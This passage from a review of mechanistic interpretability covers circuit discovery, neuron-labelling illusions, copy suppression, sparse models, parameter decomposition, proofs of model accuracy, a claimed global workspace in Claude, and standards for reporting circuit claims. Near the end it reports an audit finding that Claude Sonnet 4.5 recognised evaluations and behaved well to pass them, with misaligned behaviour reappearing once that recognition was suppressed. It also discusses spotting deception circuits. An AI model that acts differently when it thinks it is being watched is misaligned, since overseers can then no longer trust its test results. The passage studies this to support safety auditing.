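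Wu and Barez also ran the model without each query circuit, and it scored about as badly as a random circuit. They take this as evidence that the circuits are necessary. However, the result was much the same for circuits from every search method, including unfaithful circuits, so it does little to show whether a particular circuit is the right one. The overlap between circuits is better evidence. For one IOI sentence, they extracted seven circuits of 500 edges each: one from that sentence, five from other sentences and one from the task as a whole. All seven shared 66 edges. Seven random selections of that size would almost never share even one.

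A circuit with 5,000 edges between whole heads and blocks is still too large to read, and its nodes have no labels. Wu and Barez tried adding labels with sparse autoencoders on prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured "he" or "she". Removing gender-related features found through the most faithful of ten circuits reduced this bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful. Faithful circuits therefore pointed to more useful features, but Wu and Barez still had to trace the flow of information by hand.

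## Explaining components and models across all inputs

Attribution graphs and query circuits explain one prompt at a time. A global explanation of a component or a whole model would have to hold for every input. Researchers have attempted this for single neurons and heads, for all the weights of a small model, and for the overall organisation of a production model. They have usually had to give something up, such as a more capable model or a more detailed explanation.

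### One neuron on four kinds of text

The easiest way to label a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the label can depend on where those inputs come from. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions posted on Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each of a random selection of neurons in the last layer, they listed the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

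For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". The top sentences from the novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A researcher who had used only one source would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a misleading label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per annotated neuron across the four sources.

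Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top examples for neurons. In the controls, they found one in 82% of the lists for random directions in the activation space and 14% of the lists of random sentences. A coherent list of top examples for a neuron is therefore no evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how sentences are arranged in activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from one neighbourhood, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators also varied greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

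Within a single source, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four sources. That is still more than chance would produce, so a few labels may hold generally, but one source alone is not enough to identify them.

### One attention head on ordinary text

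McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tried to explain everything that a single attention head does on ordinary text. They chose head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers whose purpose Wang and colleagues could only guess at. They claim that its main job is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
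2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for words such as "war".

The rule also explains why the head lowers the right answer's score on IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence, so the head suppresses it. This hurts the model on IOI but reduces its average error on ordinary text. The rule also accounts for some self-repair. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, and these heads account for 39% of the recovery in logit difference that McDougall and colleagues measured on IOI.

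Part of the evidence comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, the head responds to a prediction of the token by attending to that token more than to any other. However, both calculations use simplified inputs, and McDougall and colleagues found that these don't fully reproduce the head's attention on real text.

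To measure how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, they designed an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replaces the rest with averages. From each remaining token, it keeps only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They ran this on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, and calculated

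share explained = 1 − (average KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL divergence with the head's direct effect mean-ablated)

If mean-ablating the head's direct effect changes the output by 0.100 on average, and keeping only copy suppression changes it by 0.023, the explanation accounts for 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%, but it varies considerably with the test used.

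| Test | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Main test | 76.9% |
| Main test, on the 1% of predictions that the head affects most | 88.1% |
| Net change in the model's loss instead of KL divergence | 82% |
| Absolute change in the model's loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and two fitted numbers per token | 61% |

The main test uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't check whether copy suppression predicts how strongly the head attends to them. The last two rows suggest that copy suppression predicts this only in part. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when, or how much, the head suppresses a word.

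Similar filters recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers, though none reached this head's 76.9%. Some of that score therefore comes from how permissive the filter is. Even so, the account describes the head's main role on the full range of text the model was trained on, which none of the IOI studies attempted. It covers only one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium, and weaker versions in Pythia models, but didn't work out the mechanism in those models.

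### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to interpret than an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers while setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

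They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each have two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few units as possible while holding the loss at a target, with every other unit fixed at its mean over the training data. Each unit was a single neuron or a single channel within an attention head or the residual stream. At the same target loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) with a comparable pretraining loss. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

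The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the answer.

Gao and colleagues ran a better test on a circuit for closing lists. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list, which needs two closing brackets. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake. They tried both, and the model made the predicted mistake each time. Long lists also caused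 the mistake in similarly capable dense models. These results are stronger evidence than a high ablation score because the explanation correctly predicted mistakes on inputs outside the original task.

These are still circuits for narrow tasks, but researchers hope eventually to read circuits directly from a sparse model's weights without choosing a task first. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this for the string circuit, whose main components have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and units omitted from the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace that circuit without data from the task. They also found that only some nodes in the string circuit keep a single meaning across the whole training set.

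Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. They haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond through "bridges", which are learned maps placed before every attention and MLP block. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.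 The experiments show that a bridge can transfer a useful edit, but the dense model could respond to that edit even if it computed the signal differently.

The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing. Activations with the same label were interchangeable only on some tasks. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much harder to preserve performance when they gave irrelevant units values from ordinary text than when they held them at their means.

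One argument for accepting mean ablation is that pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance far more often than help it. This reasonably supports the claim that the circuits are sufficient when all other units are fixed at their average values. But if the answer gets worse when units outside the circuit take their ordinary values, those units can influence the answer, and a full explanation would have to show why they normally don't interfere.

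Mean ablation was nevertheless stricter than patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a string or a set, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Splitting all the weights at once

Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights of an ordinary trained model into parts, so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. Two methods from 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, established the approach, mostly on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a small but full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They call their version adVersarial Parameter Decomposition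 (VPD).

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input (V) and writes one direction to its output (U). The subcomponents and the remainder Δ add up exactly to the original weights, and training keeps Δ small.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent's importance is g, the method may multiply it by any number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be at any strength or absent. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

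- the change in the model's output when an optimiser picks the most damaging strengths allowed
- the change in the output when the strengths are random
- the total importance of all subcomponents, so that each input needs few of them
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important often, which encourages the method to split them up
- the size of the remainder

The first two terms are much more demanding than an ordinary faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. If two subcomponents have opposite effects that cancel, removing both leaves the answer unchanged, so an ordinary test would treat them as irrelevant. VPD has to count both as important because removing only one changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues described the same kind of cancellation in GPT-2 small's MLP block.

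The stricter requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If the model needs parts A and B for one prompt and C and D for another, a joint explanation would keep all four. On the first prompt, C and D are then present but not needed, and everything else is absent. An ordinary test doesn't cover this mixture, so the joint explanation could fail even though each separate one passed.

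Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers, but not the embedding or unembedding. They got about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model uses an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without the remainder. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model performed equally well.

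| Subcomponents used | Loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random strengths where allowed | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The drops in performance look dramatic in the last column because models improve slowly late in training. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about a fifth. This is a modest drop for removing about 98% of the active pieces at every position, but the missing part could still matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

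The decomposition is much less robust to deliberately chosen strengths. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, 3.84 after 80 steps, and over 25 after 160 steps, when the output no longer resembled the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but the trained decomposition only approximately meets the defining requirement that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination.

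The comparison between VPD and transcoders also gave mixed results. When each method was trained with its standard objective, VPD lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when both were trained with the same objective, though VPD was more robust when the test differed from the training objective.

Unlike an attribution graph, the decomposition uses the same set of pieces on every input and doesn't require freezing attention patterns. The pieces in attention layers often span several heads, which fits Sharkey and colleagues' argument that networks don't divide naturally into their architectural parts. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which they describe as a proof of concept. But a list of 10,000 pieces doesn't yet explain the model, because researchers still have to work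 out what the pieces do and how they interact. To understand specific behaviours, Bushnaq and colleagues went back to building circuits, with subcomponents as the nodes.

### Proving a bound on every input

All the evidence so far comes from samples of inputs or from simplified calculations on weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations of models to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. The models were one-layer transformers without MLP blocks that output the largest of K numbers.

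Running a model on every input of a finite task proves its exact accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 16.8 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the count by 64. An explanation can replace most of these runs with checks on the weights. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then compare how strongly the model attends to each number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and separately check what happens when the model copies each number.

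Here is a simplified example of how such checks combine. Suppose they establish the following for some group of inputs:

- The largest number gets at least 80% of the attention.
- Full attention to the largest number would put it at least 10 logits ahead of any wrong answer.
- Full attention to the other numbers would put a wrong answer ahead by at most 20.

The right answer then leads by at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 logits, so the model must be right on every input in the group, even though the program has not run the model on any of them.

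Suppose the network also contains three small effects that the explanation doesn't cover, each of which could reduce the lead by up to 1.5 logits. On real inputs they may largely cancel out, but unless a proof shows this, it must allow for the worst case, a total reduction of 4.5 logits. This exceeds the lead of 4, so the program can no longer guarantee the answer, even if the model always gets it right. Gross and colleagues call these effects "structureless errors" and found that the way they compound is a key obstacle to short proofs.

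*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method. A researcher turns an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. Because the verifier calculates the bound from the actual weights, a wrong explanation can make the bound weaker or the calculation longer, but it can't make the bound false.

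Gross and colleagues therefore propose grading an explanation's faithfulness by how tight the bound is. The length of the proof must also count, because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding. They found preliminary evidence that better understanding makes proofs shorter.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet tried the approach on larger models with MLP blocks or normalisation. They also acknowledge that they couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies, and that the proofs produced no new insights about the models. They suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. This would ease the problem of leftover errors but give up the certainty that distinguishes a proof from an experiment.

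### A global workspace in Claude

A claim about a whole model can also describe how the model organises information, without explaining each computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes such a claim about Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It argues that the model has a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside this set.

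They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

To find these representations, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at each layer affects the model's final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

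J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's unembedding gives a ranking of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. This tool, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction in the residual stream to each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

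The lens comes from a broad sample of text, but the tests use specially written prompts. In one test, the model has to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports or countries, and then name it. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to answer "Soccer", the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, and the model answered "Rugby". Across the categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

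They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and scaled both to the same strength. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item in the top five 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so 5% of the time. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5% fell to zero.

This result is partly expected, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the words the model produces, so what remains after removing them should have less effect on its answers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees some connection between the lens and what the model can report. The claim that the model has a workspace depends more on whether the same directions also serve other functions.

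Another group of experiments tested whether the model can control the contents of the J-space. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model wrote only the sentence, but "orange" appeared in the lens. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at successive layers. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than giving no instruction, but less often than telling the model to concentrate on it.

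The clearest evidence that the J-space is selective comes from pairs of questions about the same passage. In one example, the passage described past events. When the model predicted the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens as it read the same words. The model therefore seems to use tense in both cases, but to put the name of the tense in the J-space only when the question requires it.

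Gurnee and colleagues also report that when its J-space is suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. They repeated key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They don't claim that the models reproduce the brain's architecture, because a transformer has no obviously separate processors competing for access and no recurrent loops through which to broadcast information. They also note that the lens, in its basic form, finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss other parts of the workspace.

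Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from experts the researchers invited, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two say they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. This exchange gave the claim expert scrutiny before publication, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

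## What a case study warrants

Wider claims need more evidence. The claim that Claude has a global workspace covers a whole model, so it needs more evidence than the claim that 26 heads perform IOI, which covers one task. Two claims about the same heads and prompts can also need very different amounts of evidence if one asserts that something is present and the other that something is absent.

### Claims of presence and absence

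In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a claim of each kind on GPT-2 small. They copied the activations of a set of attention heads from a run on one IOI prompt into a run on another and measured how often this transferred the answer. GPT-2 small's circuit size, which they define as the smallest number of heads whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, was three heads.

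To show that three heads can carry the answer, a researcher needs only one set of three that passes. To show that no smaller set can, she has to rule out all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs. In this case every one of them failed. If the researchers had checked only half and found nothing, a pair in the other half could still have passed. (The result doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. The rest of the model runs normally in this test, so the three heads only have to carry the answer, not work it out.)

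Even this exhaustive result applies only to attention heads, on these prompts and at this threshold. It doesn't rule out that a small set of MLP neurons would be enough, or that a pair of heads would be enough on other sentences.

The paper also derives how many trials a claim needs. Let D* be the information that the best available experiment yields per trial for telling the real mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. A procedure that is sure to confirm the true claim eventually, and that confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

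ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300. For the claim that a small circuit exists, D* shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. A set that clears the threshold by one percentage point therefore needs roughly 25 times as many trials as one that clears it by five.

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, and this can happen when part of a system is unobserved. One of the paper's examples uses a network of four units and measures its integrated information, which is how much of the network's causal structure would be lost by cutting it into parts. When one unit goes unrecorded, networks with values anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. The largest possible value for a network of this size is 1.21 bits, so the recordings barely narrow the range. Language models are very different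 from these toy networks, but an auditor faces the same problem if she never examines the part that matters, and running more prompts may not help.

Nobody can test every set of components in a large model, so most claims that a circuit is absent rest on a search that found nothing. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to state how much the search covered. For example, researchers would write that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. This is much better, but the percentage can still mislead. Attribution scores come from particular prompts, and if none of those prompts led the model to deceive, every part of a deception circuit could have a low score.

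A claim that a mechanism is absent also depends on how often the search finds mechanisms that are present. Researchers can estimate this by planting mechanisms in test models. If the search finds 60% of them and never raises a false alarm, an auditor who began at 50% should still put the probability that a mechanism is present at 29% after an empty search (0.4/1.4). This assumes that natural mechanisms are as easy to find as planted ones, and He and colleagues cite audits that missed even planted ones.

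Some claims of absence are easy to overlook. "The circuit" implies that there is no other. "A circuit" is safer, since Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits in one tiny network. "We removed the circuit for deception" implies that no other route to the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues use a similar claim as an example of false confidence, because a backup pathway may emerge after the removal.

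Presence claims can fail too. A subgraph that does a task when everything else is ablated may not do it in the intact model, and a well-tested account of what the parts do may be incomplete. In the dispute over how networks compose permutations, a third paper argued in 2025 that the coset account and the earlier one were both incomplete, and proposed a broader framework that includes them. Barez and colleagues conclude from this history that researchers should treat a mechanistic finding as the best explanation of the current evidence, not as definitive.

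### From one model to others

If features and circuits recur across models, researchers can apply what they learn from small models to large ones. If not, each new model will need a lot of separate work, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found a good deal of consistency. They studied IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and a pronoun task at 154 points in the training of Pythia models. They extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters using EAP-IG, keeping the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

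Most of the models learned each task after similar amounts of training, and the relevant kinds of head appeared at about the same time. Name movers, for instance, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later gained or lost these roles, but the overall procedure for IOI stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

The kinds of attention head found in GPT-2 small carried over to Pythia better than their effects did. Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, but heads of the same kind help in Pythia. They help because the model already strongly predicts both names by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often. Someone relying on the GPT-2 study would have correctly expected to find these heads in Pythia but misjudged their effect on the answer.

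The method may also partly explain the consistency. Tigges and colleagues scored heads for roles that earlier studies had described, so they were more likely to notice familiar parts than unfamiliar ones. All their models came from one family, and they didn't study fine-tuning, which many deployed models go through.

He and colleagues found more variation when they counted the attention heads each model needs. They compared GPT-2 small with five models that share its architecture and differ from each other only in random seed. All six get at least 98.9% of IOI prompts right. GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer, while each of the other five has exactly one pair that can carry it. With a threshold of 0.95, some of the five need two heads and others need three. In one language model, the number of heads needed rose from two to three and returned to two during the second half of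 training.

These findings are compatible with those of Tigges and colleagues, because a small change in success rate can move a set of heads across a threshold and change the count, even if the kinds of head and their arrangement stay the same. So it is reasonable to say that Pythia models solve IOI with name movers and copy suppression heads, but not that models of a given size need two heads.

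Sometimes the procedure itself differs between networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a task can have many possible solutions, and cite Zhong and colleagues (2023), who found that networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition.

A claim about models in general needs a sample of models, and five is a small sample. If 45% of all possible seeds produced a model with no sufficient pair of heads, there would still be about a 5% chance that five randomly chosen seeds all produced models with such a pair (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A sample of seeds also supports claims only about the architecture and training recipe those models share.

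### How researchers choose cases

Tigges and colleagues say they chose their tasks because the tasks are simple and even their smaller models can do them. This makes sense for a study that compares models of different sizes, but it leaves open whether the results hold for harder tasks. Selection can also make circuits look more common than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 behaviours have a compact circuit. Researchers try the 15 most promising, find circuits for 12, and publish only those. Every published paper then reports a circuit, although only a fifth of the behaviours have one.

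Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report carefully selected examples or narrow sets of prompts, and may leave out failures and coverage statistics. Lindsey and colleagues give a rough success rate for attribution graphs, which is useful because so few papers report one.

The range of models studied is also narrow. Tigges and colleagues left models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their circuit searches because of the cost. Anthropic has studied much larger models, but outside researchers can't repeat those experiments without access to the models' internals.

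He and colleagues tried to limit one kind of selection by registering claims before testing them. For seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they registered 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism, along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220, and 89% fell within the predicted range of interventions. Registration stops researchers from choosing a claim to fit the result, but it doesn't make the tasks representative. For that, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from a defined collection and report every attempt.

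### Partial explanations and levels of description

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of particular cases don't add up to an understanding of how an AI system works as a whole. They think safety requires this wider understanding because people need to anticipate what a system will do in untested situations. They criticize methods that, for example, show which parts of an input mattered for one decision, and propose mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. But a collection of circuits for separate narrow tasks is open to much the same criticism.

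One example suggests that a partial explanation can still be widely useful. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if it had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict. The explanation covered only a small part of the model, but that part affected many inputs.

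Williams and colleagues make a more general case for partial explanations. They describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and point out that each part may be a mechanism too. A neuron's firing, for example, depends on the opening and closing of ion channels. They argue that no level is uniquely correct, and that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does.

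On this view, an account of IOI in terms of attention heads can be useful even though it leaves out neurons, as long as the researcher says which level it describes.

### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how far the field should try to go beyond partial explanations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that several breakthroughs had convinced him the effort had a real chance of success.

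*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, also defends the goal of full understanding. Its author argues that behaviour alone may not show whether a model is scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative. Future systems will also probably differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works can better tell when it will stop working.

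As evidence of progress, the author compares the IOI circuit, which has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, with circuits in sparse models that need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. The author acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. The author also admits that randomly selected neurons in these models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. That is a serious limitation, since fully understanding a model would require understanding its other neurons too.

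One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to a single question would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter had once hoped that weaker, heuristic arguments would be enough, but self-repair and negative heads had made them less optimistic.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* proposes working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with proxy tasks, objective tests whose results would change researchers' minds about whether they are nearing the real goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it relied too heavily on measures such as reconstruction error. It learned more by testing a prediction, which proved mostly false, that classifiers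 built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

The team doesn't rule out success for more ambitious work. But its leader, Neel Nanda, thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. If Nanda is right, examining a model's internals might expose some deception but couldn't reliably rule it out.

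Some critics think the pragmatic programme gives up too much. One commenter argued that people can rarely foresee the uses of a major scientific discovery, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have justified their work by its expected applications.

Others doubt the whole approach. Another commenter, a long-time sceptic, called the team's change of direction entirely foreseeable. Williams and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) for the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, and reply that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to favour the lowest level. There is also a practical objection. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports only limited use of these methods outside research, and Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current mechanistic tools gave automated auditing agents no clear advantage.

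### An example from a safety assessment

The DeepMind team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

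This is good evidence that the original 0% wasn't a reliable sign that misalignment was absent. It doesn't establish that the true rate is 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the rate might be higher if the model didn't detect the test at all. Changing activations can also disturb a model in other ways, which researchers can check by subtracting other directions of the same size. A careful report would therefore give the rate with and without the intervention, and present neither as the rate in ordinary use.

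The audit also didn't need a circuit. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2025) notes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The researchers could measure the effect of steering on behaviour without explaining how the model recognises a test.

### Rewording a claim about IOI

Almost every part of the sentence "We have found the circuit that language models use to work out who receives an object" goes beyond the evidence from the original IOI study.

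| Wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "the circuit" | Implies that there is no other | "a circuit of 26 attention heads" |
| "language models" | The study covered one model | "GPT-2 small" |
| "use" | The main test shows what the heads can do when the other heads are held at their averages | "is enough to recover 87% of the mean logit difference" |
| "work out who receives an object" | The score compares two names, on sentences from 15 templates | "prefer the right name on these sentences" |

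A version that matches the evidence might read:

In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 attention heads recovers 87% of the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names on sentences from 15 templates. We held all other heads at their averages over similar sentences with unrelated names and left the MLP blocks running. Separate experiments support the roles we give to the name mover and S-inhibition heads on these sentences. The circuit is incomplete, because removing some groups of its heads affects the circuit and the full model very differently. We did not test other models.

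Even an abstract has room for the claim that 26 heads are enough to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on templated sentences.

### What to report

CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, evaluates a circuit in six ways:

- **Causal patching** measures faithfulness when everything outside the circuit is pushed towards its values on a counterfactual prompt.
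- **Ablation faithfulness** replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages.
- **Stability** compares circuits found from different samples of the data.
- **Robustness** tests the circuit on paraphrases, added distractions and other counterfactuals.
- **Baseline comparison** uses random circuits of the same size, and circuits selected by the size of their weights.
- **Generalisation** divides the circuit's score on a related task by its score on the original.

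An optional seventh check measures how consistently an intervention based on the circuit works when researchers repeat the search.

The list is a good start, but the first two checks both test whether the circuit is sufficient. None of the six checks examines what the full model loses without the circuit, whether the circuit is specific to one task, or whether the labels on its parts are right. The generalisation ratio can also make a poor circuit look good, because a circuit that scores 0.3 on both tasks gets a perfect ratio of 1.

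Barez and colleagues would add tests of necessity, of specificity, and of whether an explanation helps people. In the last test, researchers ask people to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, then compare the accuracy of those who have seen the explanation with the accuracy of those who haven't.

Taken together with the problems found in published circuits, these proposals suggest that a report should state:

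1. The exact model and training checkpoint, the prompts and counterfactuals, the output score, and why the researchers chose the task.
2. The units of the circuit, whether the test kept nodes or edges, and which parts of the model ran normally throughout.
3. The formula for faithfulness and the full ablation procedure, with results for more than one replacement value and the spread across prompts.
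4. The effect of ablating the circuit in the full model, and the largest completeness gap found, with the number of subsets searched.
5. The results for random circuits of the same size, and the damage that ablating the circuit does to other tasks.
6. How much the circuit changes with new samples, settings and search methods.
7. Its faithfulness on new kinds of prompt, including some designed to break the explanation, next to the score of a circuit extracted from those prompts.
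8. The evidence for each label, kept separate from the evidence for the circuit as a whole, and any predictions the researchers made before running the experiments.
9. The parts of the model they didn't examine, and the other tasks they tried without finding a circuit.
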